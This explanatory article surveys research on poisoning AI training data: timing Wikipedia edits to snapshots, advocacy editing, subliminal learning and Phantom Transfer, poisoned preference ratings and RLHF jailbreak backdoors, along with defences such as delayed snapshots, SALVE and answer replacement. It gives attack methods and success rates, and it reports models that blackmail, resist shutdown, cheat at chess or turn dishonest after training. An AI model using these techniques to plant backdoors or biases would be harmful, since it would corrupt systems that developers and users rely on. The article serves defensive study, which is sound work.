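The Wikimedia Foundation does not want AI developers to crawl Wikipedia page by page, so it publishes snapshots, also called dumps, of the whole encyclopedia. A snapshot keeps any bad edit that is live at the moment of copying, and Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that an attacker could predict that moment.

In 2022, snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The programs that made them worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could use earlier snapshots to estimate when the next one would reach a particular article. Most of their predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

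They also needed to know how long bad edits last. Planting some would have harmed Wikipedia, so they studied existing edits instead. They searched editors' comments on all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for phrases that usually indicate a revert, then measured the time between each revert and the edit immediately before it. About half the reverts came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour.

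This method can underestimate or overestimate how long editors take to revert vandalism. The measured time is too short if the bad edit was older than the one immediately before the revert. The method also misses bad edits that nobody ever noticed, which makes editors look faster than they are. But it includes reverts of honest mistakes and disputed changes, which may take editors longer.

The researchers combined the two sets of measurements to estimate how often a well-timed edit would succeed. They counted an edit as successful only if it appeared before the earliest time the snapshot could have reached the article and survived until the latest. By this strict standard, someone who edited every English article once could have poisoned 6.5% of them.

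Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on internet addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, which raises the estimate. However, they allowed only one attempt per article, which lowers it, since a persistent vandal could try again after each revert.

A smaller attack seems more plausible, since 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor in earlier experiments. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to place that many. All of the edits would have to target the same snapshot, because the next snapshot would contain the corrected articles. Thousands of bad edits within a day would attract attention, and patrollers who noticed the pattern would presumably revert the rest faster than usual.

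### Smaller language editions

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The same caveats about bans and speed limits apply, and the researchers consider rates this high unlikely in practice.

The higher rates were due more to predictable snapshot timing than to slow moderation. Snapshots of small editions take less time, and their pace is steadier because these editions change less from one snapshot to the next, so it is easier to predict when the snapshot will reach an article.

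Developers of multilingual models also depend more on Wikipedia, because many languages have little other text online. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Wikipedia's text can be poor even without an attacker. For *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran all the non-English editions through filters normally used for web pages. The filters removed a large percentage of the text, and the researchers found systematic quality problems in the removed text.

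The German edition would have been an interesting comparison, but the researchers could not get the snapshots they needed. Its system of approving edits determines which version of an article readers see. A snapshot that copies the newest version would still include unapproved edits, so the system protects training data only if the snapshot uses the approved version.

### Waiting before the snapshot is final

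Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. The revert times they reported show how much this would help. Suppose the snapshot copies 1,000 bad edits, all of which editors will eventually revert.

| Time allowed for corrections | Share reverted in time | Bad edits left in the snapshot |
|---|---:|---:|
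| 5 minutes | 50% | 500 |
| 1 day | 90% | 100 |

The longer wait cuts the remainder to a fifth, so an attacker would need five times as many edits for the same result. A snapshot that developers use for months loses little by being a day older. Only corrections from trusted editors should count, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good material.

The fivefold reduction applies to an average mix of bad edits. An attacker who can choose where to edit would pick rarely visited articles or language editions with few moderators, where more than 10% of bad edits probably survive the first day.

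The other proposal was to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker would then have to keep the bad text live for the whole period to be sure of success. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to a revert at 2.5 hours. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and may reach the article at any point, the chance that it arrives while the bad edit is live is about

2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%.

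This is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the existing system, but the comparison makes the remedy look worse than it is. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate for an attacker with imperfect timing. With perfect timing, an edit would need to last only a few minutes, and about half do. But random order is less effective if someone with many accounts keeps restoring a reverted edit, because each restoration adds to the time during which the snapshot might copy it. The waiting period is better protection because it lets editors remove bad text after the snapshot has captured it.

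### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness when the researchers reported it. It has since rebuilt much of its export system, but for other reasons. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025), an engineer lists simpler code and more reliable exports as the main goals. The new exports draw on a stored table of page versions and start on the 1st of the month. In a full run, exporting the complete history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours. The engineers' plans don't include a random export order or a waiting period.

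The stored table may still change the attack. If its contents are fixed before the export begins, the order in which the program exports the articles no longer matters. An attacker would instead need to know when the table was last updated, which could be harder or easier to predict than the old schedule.

In January 2026 the Foundation also stopped producing mid-month snapshots (Wikimedia Foundation, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). This gives an attacker half as many chances to time an edit to a snapshot, but each snapshot stays in use for longer. The file with the current text of every article, a common starting point for training sets, remains on the old system. By August 2026 the Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page was directing users to the new exports.

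AI developers can apply the remedy without waiting for Wikimedia to adopt it. The full-history export lists every version of an article with the time of each edit, so a developer could take the newest version that had stood unchanged for at least a day. On busy articles this might mean using somewhat older text. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial data service, has attached a revert-risk score to article versions since May 2024 and now provides hourly update files, according to its *API Changelog*. Its customers can skip risky versions or check later files for reverts.

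### Hashes and swapped content

The new exports also come with SHA-256 hashes, the kind of digital fingerprint described earlier. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) explains how downloaders can use them to verify the files. If the export had captured a bad edit, the hash would still match, because the edit was already in the file when the hash was computed.

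Hashes are much more useful for image datasets, where anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures it hosted. In a simulation on their own computers, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of one large dataset. This made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. A hash check would have rejected all the replacements.

Checking images against their original hashes would also reject many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, compressed or otherwise changed the rest. The researchers looked for signs of a real attack and found none, though one domain had a new owner who served advertisements. If nearly all the changes were innocent, the check would wrongly reject about 62% of the images still online.

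A check based on perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike, would accept most of these changes. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match such a hash, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

### An editing campaign that broke no rules

Delays and hashes cannot stop an edit that Wikipedia's editors accept. Brazilek and colleagues studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers. The edits added sourced facts about animal welfare to 115 articles, many of them about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. One described a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. According to the study, the edits followed Wikipedia's policies and survived its normal review, but the group deliberately gave prominence to animal welfare.

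The researchers used three methods to test whether such edits influence language models. The first, TrackStar, compares the directions in which a document and a question would shift a model's parameters during training, and gives the document a high score for that question if the directions are similar. The researchers took 36 pairs of passages from 31 articles. In each pair, one passage was a welfare edit and the other covered something else in the same article, such as the company's history. They used Llama 3.1 8B to score all 72 passages against 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people.

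The table shows how many of the highest-scoring passages were welfare edits. By chance, it would be about half.

| Passages counted | Welfare questions | General questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

The second method, MAGIC, estimates how a model's predictions would change if a document were left out of its training. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, five times on text from 118 of the edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, changing the order of the documents each time. On welfare questions, the ten most influential documents were welfare edits every time. On general questions, four to six of the top ten were welfare edits, about what chance would produce.

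Edits that gave specific facts had the most influence. Those that ranked highly in several runs mostly described dated commitments, named critics or particular laws, while short statements of a politician's position tended to rank low.

For the third method, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random passages. They then measured each copy's perplexity (lower is better) on both kinds of text.

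| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on other text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The model trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity on welfare text than the model trained on other text, and 29% lower than the original model.

### How far the evidence goes

Brazilek and colleagues conclude from these results that 125 edits have already shaped how the leading language models handle animal welfare. The experiments show only that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text about animal welfare, which would be true of almost any subject.

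The main difficulty is the choice of controls. In the second and third methods, the comparison text was unrelated to animal welfare, so the results could reflect the influence of the group's edits or of the subject in general. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a future comparison with welfare text by other writers. They considered using the same articles as they were before the edits, but decided against it because the overlapping content would have made the two sets harder to tell apart. Yet that comparison would have come closest to measuring what the edits changed. The first method has a better control because both passages come from the same article, but it still compares welfare text with text about something else.

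The perplexity figures are also in some doubt. The abstract describes the welfare text in the test as "held-out", meaning the model had not trained on it. But according to the method description, the researchers tested each model on the same two sets of passages they had used for training. If the method description is right, much of the improvement could be memorisation.

None of the methods measured what a chatbot tells its users. The study lists this as a limitation, but *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary for a wider audience, presents the work as showing that advocates can influence what models say. A model can become better at predicting sentences about battery cages without becoming more critical of the cages. A stronger test would train two models on data that differ only in the edits, fine-tune both as usual, and compare their answers. The researchers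 who poisoned comments about Boeing and Airbus ran a similar test and found that fine-tuning removed most of the shift in their larger models.

It is also hard to know how much the effect would shrink in a commercial model, where 125 edits are a minute part of the data. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the dilution is modest. They compare a model trained on 15 trillion tokens with one trained on 1 trillion, and assume that the larger model sees Wikipedia three times at triple weight:

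15 / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.7.

After allowing for uncertainty, they expect the effect to be two to five times weaker than in their experiments. But in the second and third experiments, they fine-tuned a finished model on a small collection in which the edits made up half or all of the documents, rather than adding the edits to a trillion tokens. The effect could be far weaker in a commercial training run.

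According to the paper, news articles and press releases also repeat many of the same facts, which would strengthen what a model learns from Wikipedia. This is plausible, but the repetition makes the edits less important, because a model could learn the facts without them.

One of the three authors, Gnauck, belongs to the group whose edits they studied, and the paper discloses that the authors are affiliated with animal-welfare research organisations. These ties give them a reason to want a positive result, since the paper recommends Wikipedia editing to advocates as a cheap way to influence AI, but they don't make the measurements wrong. The researchers offer to share their data and models, so an independent group could run the missing comparisons.

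### Advocacy, poisoning or a misaligned input

Brazilek and colleagues reject comparisons with poisoning because the edits are factual and within the rules. There is a good case for this view. Wikipedia's volunteers write about what interests them, and an article on military history is no less useful because its author loves the subject. If a supermarket made a public promise about eggs, training a model on that fact lets it answer more questions correctly. The edits are also public, so anyone who thinks they are unbalanced can change them.

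If poisoning means supplying material in order to change how an AI system behaves, however, whether an edit counts depends on the editor's purpose, not the edit's accuracy. The first 125 edits may well have been written for Wikipedia's readers, with the effect on AI an afterthought. Someone who follows the paper's suggestion and adds several hundred more to influence future models would be poisoning them in this sense, even if every sentence were true and well sourced. The term sounds harsh for a campaign about hens, but a tobacco company or a government could use the same method. Brazilek and colleagues mention corporate reputation management and a small group that gained control of how the Serbo-Croatian editions were run.

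The edits are a misaligned input if they push a model away from what its developers intend, whatever the editors' motives. A developer who wants a model to know companies' records would probably welcome them, but one who wants balanced answers might object if the model started answering simple questions about a restaurant chain with a paragraph on chicken farming. The study provides no evidence that this happens. If it did, the cause would be the combined emphasis of many edits, and an editor checking a single article for accuracy and sources would have no reason to reject any of them.

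An edit's purpose is the hardest thing for a curator to judge, because an advocate and a neutral volunteer can add the same sentence with the same source. The balance of coverage is easier to examine. Wikipedia's editors can check whether a section is too long for its article and review one account's edits together. AI developers can compare a model's answers before and after adding a new Wikipedia snapshot. These checks don't require proof of bad faith, and they would also catch unintended imbalance.

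## Training examples that look harmless one by one

Curators of fine-tuning data, like Wikipedia's editors, can miss a problem that builds up over many items. Language models often write the answers in this data. A curator checking an outsider's dataset would normally look for false, harmful or strange examples. Since 2025, researchers have built datasets that change a model's behaviour even though almost every example would pass such a review.

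### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiments, they instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as the cat. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

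Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained only a very small adapter, a set of parameters added to the model, but 3% of the time when they trained all of the model's own parameters. With 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly. The results for each setting come from the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so they are close to the most an attacker could hope for.

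In the original experiments, the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did not give a Qwen model the teacher's preference, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. The need for a matching base model gives shared projects only limited protection, because many announce which open model they build on, and an attacker can use the same one.

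Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. They found no transfer without LoRA, the usual method of training adapters, and found that transfer also depends on a familiar context. In one test, a student trained with Qwen's default opening instruction named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present and in 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training. The later results with 500,000 lists contradict the claim that the effect requires an adapter, but not the finding about context, because Feng and colleagues kept the default instruction throughout.

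Behaviors as well as preferences can pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher model had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Another student, trained on numbers from a model that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a contributor of plain text would not normally supply. A version of the French backdoor also worked with text alone, but it required 4.5 million lists.

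### Why one example reveals so little

The hidden instruction slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number. Suppose an average list is 1% more likely to come from a cat-loving teacher than from an ordinary one. A reviewer who sees one list learns almost nothing, since the odds are 1.01 to 1. Over a thousand lists the odds multiply:

1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000 to 1.

Training on all thousand lists pushes the student repeatedly in the same direction. A reviewer could also combine the evidence across the lists, but would first have to think of checking for a link to cats.

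An attacker may not need to write any training examples. In logit-linear selection (Aden-Ali and colleagues, 2026), the attacker chooses items from an existing dataset of rated answers, favouring those that would be slightly more natural for a model if it had the desired trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used this method to select 25,000 comparisons out of 740,000. They made one selection for sycophancy and another for malicious behaviour. Training on either selection strengthened the corresponding trait in all five models they tried, four of which were unrelated to the model used for the selection. Every comparison was a genuine item from a public dataset, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject any of them.

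### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., February 2026) showed a similar effect with ordinary answers, which are a less unusual contribution to a chatbot than number lists. The researchers used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions that range from converting temperatures to writing stories. A teacher model answered them briefly while under a hidden instruction to favour a target, which was Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed answers that mentioned the target or showed any sympathy for it that another model could detect. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

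The researchers fine-tuned four models on the resulting data, asked each one 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...", and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean, concise answers almost never did. Unlike the number lists, this data worked across model families. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3, the attack success rate was 80% for Reagan, 64% for Catholicism, 50% for the United Kingdom and 33% for Stalin, even after the researchers had removed a random tenth of the examples.

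Random removal was the baseline among the 11 defences tested. Two defences compared word frequencies with those in other data, two used a language model as a judge, and one had a model paraphrase every answer. Four converted the examples to numbers and looked for unusual groups or outliers. The last was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison. One of the judges received a full description of the attack and its target, which a real curator would not have.

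The table gives the success rates for GPT-4.1 mini after some of these defences.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan by more than two thirds and roughly halved the rate for Catholicism. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both paraphrasing and the judge as marginal, but that is a fair description only of the judge. Paraphrasing worked less well on the full GPT-4.1, where the rate for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so a difference of ten points is five answers, and the apparent rise for the United Kingdom may be chance. Paraphrasing looks like a partial defence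 that is not enough on its own.

The informed judge caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. This was a hard test, because the researchers had already used the same model to remove everything it could detect before they finished the dataset. A real attacker could do the same, but would not know which judge the curator would use.

### When Phantom Transfer weakens

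In most of these tests the entire dataset was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for simple backdoors. This result helps large projects, because someone who supplies 1% of a fine-tuning set would probably achieve little by this method.

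The success rate also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. It passed 50% with 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts but stayed below 20% with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended ones. An open-ended prompt, such as a request for a story, leaves more room for a slanted answer than a sum does.

The attack's strength was also hard to predict. In three other models, the success rate for Reagan ranged from 6% to 96%, and the model with the highest rate for Reagan had the lowest for Catholicism, at 12%. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it refused to adopt that attitude.

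Subtle wording may account for much of the effect. The informed judge removed one answer from the British dataset that listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party, and the paraphrasing model changed this to "trash bags". Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, questions whether the original filters were good enough, since they might miss associations such as London with rain. Feng and colleagues report that, according to follow-up work, people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data.

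This makes the poison easier to explain, but reviewing examples one by one would still miss it, because no curator would reject an answer for mentioning bin liners. A person who read several hundred answers together might notice that they all sounded British. There is little evidence that a model can do this. In the discussion of *Subliminal learning across models*, a forerunner of Phantom Transfer, a commenter showed Claude three poisoned datasets without revealing their targets. Claude identified the one favouring Stalin as pro-Russian, but misidentified the one favouring New York as an attempt to make models hallucinate and the one favouring the United Kingdom as an attempt to make them worse at design.

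### Innocent facts that add up to a persona

A small share of the training data can be enough to change a model's behaviour when the facts in it point to one person. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Adolf Hitler by training it on harmless-looking facts about him. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data contained 90 such examples and 3,000 ordinary ones, so the facts made up about 3% of the set. Many people share any one fact, such as a favourite composer, but hardly anyone matches all 90. The model seems to have inferred whom the facts described and behaved like him. In another experiment by the same group, training on outdated names for birds made a model act as if it were living in the 19th century.

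Researchers previously invented these datasets by hand or came across them by accident. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Their programs searched for ordinary-looking sets of about 150 examples that would produce a chosen behaviour in a model trained on them, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. They found 6,575 sets covering eight behaviours.

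In a test using 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted the behaviour a dataset would cause in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%. This suggests that curators should use models to help with review. Still, curators have a harder task than the participants did, because nobody gives them a list of possible side effects to choose from.

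The number of datasets overstates the danger somewhat. A set counted if it made the behaviour measurably more common and at least three test answers showed it, so some of the effects may be small. The model also trained on each set alone, and the search used a model with just 1.7 billion parameters, although many of the sets worked on other models too.

Such side effects also happen by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that the company discovered this only after releasing the model. The data looked like ordinary training material, and there was no sign that anybody meant harm.

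### Checking the dataset as a whole

Filters are still worth running, because they stop cruder attacks. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a word-frequency filter and a model acting as judge were not told about an older backdoor that used an odd trigger word, but each caught every example of it, though the judge also rejected 6% of the good examples. Once the researchers told it what to look for, the judge caught all the facts about Hitler and wrongly rejected only 0.07% of the other examples. A curator who had no reason to look for facts about Hitler might do much worse.

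Hu and colleagues tried to remove the need for a hint. Their method, SALVE, looks for the hidden instruction that best explains a whole dataset before anyone trains on it. For an instruction *s*, it measures

*L*(*s*) = average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) is the probability that the model, given the instruction *s*, would write the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. A lower *L* means a better explanation. The researchers proved that if the same model wrote the answers under an instruction *s*\*, then on average no other instruction can give a lower value.

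There are too many possible instructions to try them all, so SALVE starts with a string of adjustable numbers in place of the words and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model put the tuned numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that lower *L* the most. For number lists from teacher models that favored one of four animals, the resulting instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A method in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed instructions never named the right animal.

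SALVE also identified the animal in diluted data whenever enough poison remained to change the student. On the comparisons chosen for sycophancy or malice, it usually found a revealing instruction in at least one of three attempts, while random comparisons almost always produced a generic one. It was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. The curator also needs full access to a model's parameters. Hu and colleagues tested the method on number lists and comparisons, so its performance on Phantom Transfer's ordinary answers is still unknown.

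### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Screeners can also check where the answers came from. The closest evidence concerns traits that spread by accident, in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). After training on 10,000 prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash began to doubt that the year was 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived office scenario. Training on the same prompts with answers from two other developers' models did not have this effect.

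The team then deleted the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date, and this hardly changed the student's confusion about the year. Keeping the prompts but replacing their answers with the other models' answers removed the confusion. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with the prompts that led to role-play.

Conmy found much the same with a teacher and student from different developers. Training on answers from Google's Gemma 4 raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting 844 role-play prompts out of 20,000 left the rate at 26%, but having a third model answer those prompts lowered it to 8.7%. Stricter filtering did not help much in a similar experiment on expressions of distress, where removing nearly twice as many suspect examples lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale.

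A third experiment used a teacher that repeated Chinese state claims about subjects such as Tiananmen. Only four of its 20,000 answers touched on sensitive Chinese topics. After Conmy removed everything a classifier flagged, the student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, up from 1% before training. Adding 660 questions on these topics with honest answers cut this to about 5%.

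In these experiments, who wrote the answers mattered more than whether the answers mentioned the trait. A project could therefore accept outsiders' prompts and have a model it trusts write new answers. Unlike paraphrasing, this does not carry over the content of the suspect answers, and it does not depend on contributors being honest about their sources. But it would throw away the useful part of contributions that are valuable for their answers, such as expert medical advice. Replacing only some of the answers takes less work, but the curator has to know which ones matter, and few people would have guessed that role-play leads to blackmail.

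### Auditing the model after training

A developer can also train on the contributions and then examine the resulting model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models simple questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of the models with a plain preference for Reagan, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another at length, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

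Another version of the dataset contained a backdoor that made the models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, and the backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. Direct questioning was much worse at detecting this version because the questions rarely contained the trigger.

Auditors can miss a problem even when nobody has planted a trigger. Training a model on code with security flaws can make it malicious in general. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of such code and ordinary helpful answers. When 20% of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked for the answers in the format of a line of code. Models trained on flawed code alone and then on 10,000 harmless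 examples also gave some malicious answers to code-like prompts. An auditor should therefore write some test questions in the style of the contributed data, even if that data looked fine.

Screeners can inspect a model's internals without having to guess the right question to ask it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and identified the subject from the difference. Hu and colleagues note that this also works for traits passed on by subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues recommend such comparisons but did not try them against Phantom Transfer. A contribution mixed into a broad training set may also leave a fainter trace than narrow fine-tuning does.

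If an audit finds a problem, the developer has to work out which contribution caused it. Retraining without each contributor's data in turn is practical for a small adapter but not for a large model, and it can fail if one person contributed under two names.

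## Volunteer ratings: OpenAssistant and the poisoning of feedback

A curator who cannot check every contribution can ask contributors to check each other's. OpenAssistant, a public project to train an open chat assistant, relied on volunteers to write and review its training data. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that more than 13,500 people took part. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. People wrote all but 8,576 of the messages.

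### How volunteers built the conversations

Volunteers wrote the conversations as trees. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others wrote competing replies in the role of the assistant, and further volunteers continued from those replies in the role of the user. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message is a conversation, so one tree contains several. The website gave out one small task at a time, so the project lost little when someone quit halfway.

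Many people wanted to write opening prompts, and a lottery chose which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 were single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Only 10,968 were complete and fully moderated.

Under the published settings, three volunteers reviewed each message. They marked spam and breaches of the guidelines, such as hate speech or personal information, and could rate qualities like creativity and politeness on a five-point scale. The website automatically removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and moderators reviewed the other breaches. If the volunteers rejected an opening prompt, the whole conversation tree ended.

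Volunteers also ranked the assistant replies to each prompt. Under the guidelines, they were to put accuracy and helpfulness first and rank an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer. Software then merged at least three rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs. This method counts how many people prefer each reply to each of the others. It then accepts the results for each pair, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Suppose two people rank the replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A and B to C, and two of the three prefer A to B, so the merged order is A, B, C. Developers can train a reward model on these merged rankings.

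### Points, leaderboards and moderators

OpenAssistant did not pay its volunteers, but it gave them points for finished tasks, with more for laborious ones such as writing an assistant reply. Points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points for a message depended on other volunteers' ratings. A volunteer earned more if others ranked their reply highly, and could lose points if others marked it as spam. This encourages good work if reviewers check the facts, but otherwise a confident wrong answer can earn as much as a correct one.

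Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the reports, negative labels and down-votes against them. It helped a small team decide whom to investigate first. Moderators could delete one message or everything a user had written. They banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT, and the project searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could not catch all copied text.

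In a sample of 74,781 messages, reviewers and moderators had deleted 3,422, or 4.6%. An automatic toxicity detector gave the deleted messages higher average scores than the retained ones, for example 1.97% against 0.57% for obscenity. Kilcher and colleagues take this as evidence that moderation worked. But the deleted messages still scored low, perhaps because many were inaccurate, badly written, or replies to something already deleted. The comparison doesn't show how often moderation missed bad messages or wrongly removed good ones, since measuring that would require rechecking both groups. The project published the messages it had filtered out as spam, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

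A few very active people supplied a large share of the data, which probably over-represents their interests and values. The contributors were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26, but these figures seem to come from a survey of 270 people on the project's chat server and may not describe all contributors. Spanish was one of the two main languages because prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community had promoted the project. Nobody intended these biases, and reviewers from the same community are unlikely to notice them.

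The data was useful for training, though less consistently than the paper claims. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked conversations raised the average score of Falcon-40B, an open model, from 72.29 to 74.04 on a set of language tests. The average score of a smaller model, Pythia-12B, fell slightly, from 60.33 to 60.28.

### How many false preferences a backdoor needs

OpenAssistant's checks targeted spam, abuse and copied text. Later in 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested what happens when an annotator deliberately prefers the wrong answer (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*). They used about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to teach models to be harmless. In some of these, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response counted as the better one. They trained reward models on the altered dataset, then used those reward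 models to train chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer of two responses the higher score.

| False comparisons | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

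About 210 false comparisons, or 0.5%, made the reward model score the harmful response higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

The finished chat models were harder to corrupt. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were false. In this last stage the model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer directly controls what the model learns from. False comparisons at 3% were enough when the researchers trained for twice as long or when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker.

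In this experiment one annotator wrote each prompt and judged the responses, with no second opinion. OpenAssistant's three rankings would make the attack harder. If an attacker supplies a share *p* of all rankings and the website assigns the work at random, the chance that the attacker supplies at least two of the three for a given prompt is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For this to reach 5%, *p* must be about 14%. One person could hardly do that much ranking by hand, but might manage it with automation and enough accounts (a Sybil attack), or by choosing which prompts to rank.

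### Teaching a model falsehoods by clicking

Commercial chatbots collect ratings from ordinary users, who can write prompts and approve or reject the answers but cannot write the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could still teach a model something false. The attacker uses prompts that the model sometimes answers with a true statement and sometimes with a false one, and approves only the false one.

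The researchers simulated such ratings and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

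Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues similarly found that simple backdoors require a fixed number of poisoned documents, whereas Rando and Tramèr thought the percentage mattered more than the number.

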